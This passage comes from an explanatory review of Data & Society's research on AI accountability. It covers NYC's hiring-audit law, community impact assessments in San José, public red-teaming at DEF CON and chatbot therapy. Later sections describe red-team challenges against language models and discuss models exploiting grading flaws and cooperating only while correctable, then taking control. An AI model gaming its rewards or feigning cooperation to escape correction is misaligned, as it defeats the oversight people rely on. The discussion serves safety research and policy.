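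The authors' reply is weaker on enforcement than on cost. They warn that companies allowed to choose how to show compliance may do it with a superficial checklist. They expect standards to develop through practice and lawsuits, as happened with environmental assessments after 1970. This is a reasonable account of how environmental law grew, but that took decades, and AI products change within months. The authors also note that for a long time American courts did not reliably protect minority communities in environmental cases.

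### New York City's hiring law

New York City took a much narrower approach with Local Law 144, which it enacted in 2021 and began to enforce on 5 July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The audit tests whether the tool selects some groups less often than others or gives them lower scores.

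The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can keep using it after publishing the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

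The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives:

- the date of the audit and the date when the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
- the number of applicants, including those whose sex or race is unknown
- the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these

Employers must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that they will use such a tool.

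An impact ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it leaves out a lot. A tool that selects 3 of 10 people from one group and 5 of 10 from another also has a ratio of 0.6, although the difference is only two people and could easily be due to chance. A tool that picks applicants at random would tend to have ratios near 1 but would still reject many of the best applicants. The law does not require ratios for age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identify problems with the law, including which demographic groups it covers and how reliable the data are. They work for a company that makes software for these audits, which gives them both direct experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave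 the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### "Null compliance"

Metcalf and Briana Vecchione of Data & Society helped study how employers responded. The team, led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, published *Null Compliance* in 2024. In the study, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices as a job applicant might, and recorded what they found for 391 employers. Only 18 employers (just under 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

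The roughly 95% of employers for which students found no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and under the city's rules a score counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and nobody outside the company can easily check. Students may also have missed documents posted in an obscure place. Wright's team used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit does not show whether an employer broke the law.

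Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. These audits are probably not typical, because employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, or to stop using the tool. The high ratios therefore might not mean that most hiring tools treat groups fairly equally.

What *Assembling Accountability* calls the catalyzing event had failed, because the actor decided for itself whether it had to be assessed. Canada's defense department had avoided assessment in much the same way. The result also weakens the case for narrow assessments. Local Law 144 requires only a few numbers and no public consultation, and it has still been hard to enforce. A law with broader duties would have the same problem if companies could exempt themselves.

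### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The forum was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, covering the two years from July 2023. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

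The word "possible" matters because the state's auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the comptroller's office said that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so complaints are a poor way to find violations.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who advise employers, still cited the audit as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement. They also described an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits using it to discriminate. New York City Council's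 *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab

Data & Society had by then begun to carry out assessments itself. On 10 May 2023, Data & Society (2023) announced the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, or AIMLab, to develop ways of measuring the effects of automated systems in the public interest. Semafor reported that Metcalf compared the lab's work to the environmental assessments developers often have to complete before building. Tamara Kneese was the lab's project director, and Meg Young succeeded her.

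One of the lab's first three pilots concerned cameras used by the city of San José, California. Another, with the organizations Kwanele and Mozilla, concerned support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa. The third involved a wellness company in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* says that participants did not need technical knowledge to question a system's purpose or foresee its consequences. They worried that AI could retraumatize survivors of violence or make people dependent on a wellness chatbot, and they asked whether automation suited the problem.

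Data & Society says that technical audits alone would have missed these risks. This is plausible, because a test of a chatbot's accuracy would not normally cover whether users might come to rely on it too much. But the participants were predicting harms, and they could be wrong. To judge the method, someone would have to compare their predictions with what happened over a system's first year or two of use.

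By September 2024, the lab's staff preferred to call their work "impact engagement", as they explained in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024). The new name better fits the pilots, which relied on conversations with affected people.

### Cameras in San José

The program's most informative study of government use of AI is about a pilot in San José. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, drove it periodically through one district and gave the images to companies to train their software. The software was meant to detect potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles people might be living in.

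The city's privacy office was already working with AIMLab on an assessment when *The Guardian* reported on the cameras in 2024. Young and Kneese (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that residents had raised many of the same concerns as the article. The residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Some questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents, which had pushed people into living in vehicles. Most of the residents the lab heard from worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted groups representing homeless people.

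After the article caused an outcry, the city dropped its plans to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety. Young and Kneese give the newspaper much of the credit. The assessment also helped, because residents had named road safety as a priority during it, so the city had an alternative ready. But the assessment was still under way when the story broke, and nobody can know what the city would have done with the findings without the article.

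Young and Kneese conclude that organizations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns. They recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public and consider working with journalists. Working with journalists carries a risk, because assessors usually need the agency or company to cooperate before they can see the system, and an agency that expects bad publicity may refuse them access. City staff, however, told the lab that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the article's concerns.

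The lab has since used its experience to advise other governments. Data & Society made the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started. The toolkit helps government staff decide whom to consult in affected communities, and how, before their agency adopts an AI system. It cannot oblige an agency to change or abandon its plans.

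## Testing generative AI and the argument over AI safety

Generative AI produces text, images and other media from requests in ordinary language. Because it has no single purpose, its impact is harder to assess than that of a system with a known task, such as finding potholes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies and governments turned to red-teaming, the practice of probing an AI system for harmful or faulty behavior. The program's researchers studied how people organize these tests, then joined a wider argument about what it takes to make AI safe.

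### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2023, eight developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let the public try to make their models misbehave at DEF CON, an annual computer security conference in Las Vegas. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the White House had announced the event in May. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns at 21 preset challenges. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to make it claim a professional qualification, such as a therapist's license. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real flaw.

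Amateurs could evidently find faults in leading models within an hour. The figures don't show how often ordinary users would encounter these faults, because the participants were trying to make the models fail. The organizers had also fixed the challenges in advance, so the event could not reveal dangers they had not thought of. For this reason, some participants did not consider it red-teaming.

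Days later, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, welcomed the public's involvement but warned that "Red-teaming is not a plan". They thought red-teaming could help with only one of the five principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, that systems should be safe and effective. It could not give anyone privacy, an explanation of a decision or a human to appeal to. Some of this criticism came from inside the event, since Blili-Hamelin worked for one of its partner organizations.

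In October, Friedler and colleagues set out when red-teaming works. People have to agree on what counts as a failure, which is easy for a leaked card number and hard for an "unfair" answer. Outsiders need access to the system, and the company needs staff and money to fix what they find. Even then, red-teaming cannot show that a system is safe, because it covers only what the testers tried. The computer security researcher James P. Anderson had likewise argued in 1972 that if a team fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown.

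Governments were meanwhile adding red-teaming to their AI rules. That month, President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that required it of some developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose how they test those models.

### Who tests, who decides and who benefits

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is the program's main study of the subject. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events: DEF CON, a test of how models answered questions about elections, and a workshop in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They found interviewees through their own contacts and asked them to suggest others, without seeking a representative sample. Their research partner, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance,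 had helped host the DEF CON event.

Practitioners disagreed about what red-teaming is. Most AI red-teaming consists of typing prompts and studying the replies. Interviewees from computer security objected that in their field a red team examines the whole organization, including its staff and procedures. One of them said his job had never been to attack models, but to tell people they needed a risk assessment.

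Companies hire specialists or pay crowdworkers for some tests, while public events depend largely on volunteers. Two community college students at DEF CON, whom the researchers call Amari and Zuri, had different views of this volunteer testing. Amari thought the models would get safer as more people tested them. Zuri liked the idea of shifting power to the public but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data". A participant in Tulsa thought the workshop overwhelmed beginners and compared it to giving caviar to a baby.

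It is often unclear what counts as a fault. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era, apparently because Google had tried to stop it from, for example, showing only white chief executives. More testers might have caught those pictures before the public did, but they could not have settled how a model should portray people when a request leaves the choice open, because that is a dispute about values.

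Companies rarely told outside testers what they had done with the results. One tester heard only that the developers might use the prompts to update their safety filters. Another obstacle, according to an engineer who trained models, is that customers adapt a model for their own purposes, so the people who know how to reduce harm are far from those with the power to do it. Some interviewees wanted companies to publish all their results. Singh and colleagues are more cautious, because a company that has to publish may choose easier tests, and publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. They point to computer security, where the practice is to give the owner time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

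They also ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" At DEF CON, the public was mainly a resource, although participants learned something and the organizers released the data for others to use. The public could test finished models but had no say in whether or how companies built them.

As a partial answer, Singh and colleagues propose a "reasonable expectation of safety", modeled on the legal idea of a reasonable expectation of privacy. The test is whether someone showed that they expected a system to be safe, for instance by using it as its rules allow, and whether society considers that expectation reasonable. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. In February 2024, a tribunal held the airline liable because he had reasonably relied on the answer. The standard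 works well when a person can trace a loss to one reply, but it would be harder to apply to harm that builds up over months of conversation.

Researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) argues that the public knows very little about who does red-teaming and what values guide it, but the paper builds partly on Data & Society's publications. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* offers separate evidence from practitioners who create data for red-teaming. These practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook context, the type of interaction and who the user was.

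### What public testing is for

*Experimental Publics*, a paper from the same project published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, draws on 28 interviews and an argument from the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern life was too complex for ordinary citizens to govern and preferred to leave most decisions to experts. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts would serve a narrow group unless the public could tell them what it needed. He thought citizens had to be able to judge what the findings of investigations meant for their common concerns, even if they did not carry out the investigations themselves.

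The paper applies this to two uses of public feedback. "Instrumental" feedback helps a developer improve a system. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, for example, volunteers looked for harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and developers could use the results to make their models safer. "Deliberative" feedback is part of public oversight and can include asking whether a company should build something at all. Artists gave this kind of feedback when they protested against the use of their work to train image generators. Their complaint was about consent and payment, so a better filter would not have resolved it. The Tulsa workshop was mainly deliberative, and DEF CON mixed the two.

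The paper sensibly treats both as necessary, but it does not give the public much power. In the terms of *Assembling Accountability*, a public event has an actor but no forum that can impose consequences. Dewey's model also requires the public to see the findings, which companies seldom release.

### Chatbots for emotional support

In 2026, Data & Society listed three current projects for the program. One examines how people use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, companionship and mental health care, how their relationships with the chatbots develop, and where existing oversight falls short.

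Briana Vecchione, a computer and information scientist, and Livia Garofalo, a medical anthropologist, began the project together, Vecchione explains in Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* The team spent more than a year talking to users, therapists, developers and policymakers. According to Data & Society's *The Rise of AI-Supported Healthcare*, users knew that they were talking to a machine and that their data might be at risk. They valued the chatbot's constant availability, low cost, apparent privacy and freedom from judgment, often after other kinds of care had failed them. If this is typical, a notice that a chatbot is not human would do little to protect users. In *AI is Mental* (2025), Vecchione and Singh write that people were also comparing chatbots with therapy.

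The project's fullest findings are in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), by Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, who followed 18 people in the United States. They argue that chatbots have become part of the mental health system because of staff shortages, poor insurance, isolation and stigma, even though nobody designed or regulates them as care. The companies' incentives favor keeping people on the product over protecting their well-being. Singh and Garofalo had written earlier that "the system is designed to keep you talking".

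Repeated interviews are a good way to learn how someone comes to rely on a chatbot, which a single survey would miss. They are weaker evidence for the claim about incentives, since users cannot see what a company rewards its models or staff for. Interviews with eighteen people also cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. A trial could compare people who use a chatbot with similar people on a waiting list for therapy, since waiting is a more realistic alternative for many users than immediate treatment.

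Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that Americans on balance thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, depression or stress, though many were unsure. The survey collected opinions and did not measure users' health, so it is not a substitute for a trial that does.

### Laboratories and benchmarks

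The program's second project is about AI in science. Data & Society says its researchers closely observe work in laboratories to learn how AI changes what scientists accept as evidence, how they use their expertise and how they teach judgment. For instance, an observer could note whether a doctoral student checks an analysis written by AI, and what her supervisor does if she can't explain it. The team plans to use what it learns to advise funders and research institutions. The program's page reports no findings from the project, but Data & Society's *Library* (2024) lists a comment that Singh and Metcalf submitted to the American Science Acceleration Project.

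The third project is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules used to compare AI systems. Its researchers study how people turn a complex field into data, tasks and a score, and ask whether the benchmark still reflects what experts in that field know. Here too, the page describes the project but gives no findings.

The definition of sepsis is disputed, so anyone who writes a benchmark for diagnosing it has to choose one. A model could then score well by agreeing with that choice, and a reader who saw only the score wouldn't learn of the dispute. Fieldwork can uncover such choices, but measuring how much they matter would require scoring the same models under several reasonable definitions and checking whether the ranking changed.

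### The case for a sociotechnical approach to safety

All these projects assume that a technology's safety depends on both its design and the setting in which people use it, including the organization, its workers and the distribution of power. Brian J. Chen, Data & Society's policy director, and Metcalf defended this view in May 2024 in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. If they are right, testing a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* (2024), Chen and Metcalf turned the argument into a short guide for policymakers.

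One of their examples is an app for home health aides. To reduce fraud and waste in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, Congress in 2016 required aides paid through the program to use software that records their location and activities. But much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks that an app can count. Aides felt burdened and watched, and some felt the system treated them as criminals. Software that recorded every visit perfectly would still have had these problems.

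In another case, OpenAI hired a firm in Kenya to provide labeled examples that would help make its language model less likely to produce toxic text. The firm's poorly paid workers had to read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. This safety measure protected users partly by moving the harm to these workers, whom no test of the model would cover.

Chen and Metcalf call technical work necessary, but they also want developers and regulators to remain responsible after a product's release. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese (2024) conclude that governments also need staff from the humanities and social sciences. In *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Chen criticized a group of US senators for treating AI as a technical object that needs only technical safeguards.

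The examples make a convincing case that passing a test is not enough to show that a system is safe. Tests of a model alone are better for identifying systems that are too dangerous to release. If a model gives a novice reliable help with a biological weapon, for example, evaluators can conclude that releasing it would be dangerous without studying how people use it.

### Danger from more capable systems

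Many AI researchers believe that the gravest danger will come from systems more capable than those now in use. In May 2023, many industry leaders and academics signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take control away from people. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

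This is a serious challenge to a program that learns from AI in use. A system might cooperate as long as people can correct it and stop cooperating once they can't. Researchers could then observe it for years on farms and in hospitals and offices without seeing the behavior that matters most, and when they first saw it, it might be too late. Chen and Metcalf mention "catastrophic injury to humanity" among the risks of AI, but their case studies all concern harms that have already happened, and the two give no reason to think an AI takeover is unlikely.

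Singh and colleagues object to describing the danger as a conflict between AI and society, because society produces AI and already depends on it: "There is no society outside of AI for it to impact." Their objection is a useful reminder that people decide what AI to build and where to use it. But it does not answer Christiano, because something a society produces and depends on can still threaten it, as when an army overthrows the government that trains and pays it.

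Still, both views imply that a good test result is weak evidence of safety. Chen and Metcalf think so because the system will be used in a different setting, and Christiano because the model may have learned what the graders reward. An AI takeover would also depend partly on human institutions. Someone would have given the system access to computers or money, and someone might have ignored a warning or lacked the authority to act on it. Singh and colleagues recommend learning from research on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which NASA had come to treat warning signs as normal. Fieldwork inside an AI company could show whether the staff who monitor its models have time to read the alerts, and whether anyone has ever stopped a training run because of one. If the staff cannot really control the system, they could end up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for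 its failures.

Some policies would serve both sides. Outside researchers need legal protection and access to models whether they are looking for discrimination or deception, and incident reports can cover both.

The two sides compete for limited money, staff and legislators' time. In March 2024 Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology published a letter titled *Ensuring "AI Safety" Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now*. The title puts algorithmic harms first, a priority that someone who shares Christiano's view would dispute. The sociologists Tina Law and Leslie McCall (2024) argue that a safety-based approach already dominates AI governance and neglects equity. Christiano's supporters could answer that the safety problem remains unsolved even if safety dominates the discussion.

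The main disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come. If an AI takeover is a serious possibility in the near future, even a small reduction in the risk could outweigh the benefits of a better hiring law, and much more of the money should go to preventing it. If the risk is tiny, spending most of the money on it would neglect people whom AI is harming now. Ethnography cannot settle this disagreement, but it can improve the safeguards in either case.

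### Can fieldwork keep up?

Companies now release new models almost every month, and fieldwork is slow. Singh and colleagues began their research at DEF CON in August 2023 and published their report 18 months later, on 9 February 2025. Most of the interviews they quote took place in 2023, and the models from the event were out of date by the time the report appeared.

But some findings go out of date sooner than others. A list of a model's mistakes may be useless after the next release. The finding that companies seldom tell testers what they did with the results is about an organizational habit, which a new model does not change by itself. Such findings can also become outdated, especially if AI takes over the work of the people the researchers interviewed, so they need checking from time to time.

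After DEF CON, the program published an article within days, a policy brief within about two months, and a full report later. The brief already contained most of the practical advice, including the need for outside access and a plan for repairs. The full report added the testers' own accounts of what happened to their work. The brief was probably more useful to a legislator with a vote coming up.

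Publishing quickly may not be enough to influence a decision. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue from two case studies that researchers affect policy through meaningful relationships with policymakers, and that "translating" findings into simpler language is not enough. Such relationships take time to build, but an official who already knows a researcher can ask for advice the day a problem appears. Similarly, a research team that stays in touch with the same group of chatbot users, nurses or engineers could interview them within days of a major release, instead of spending months finding people and gaining their trust.
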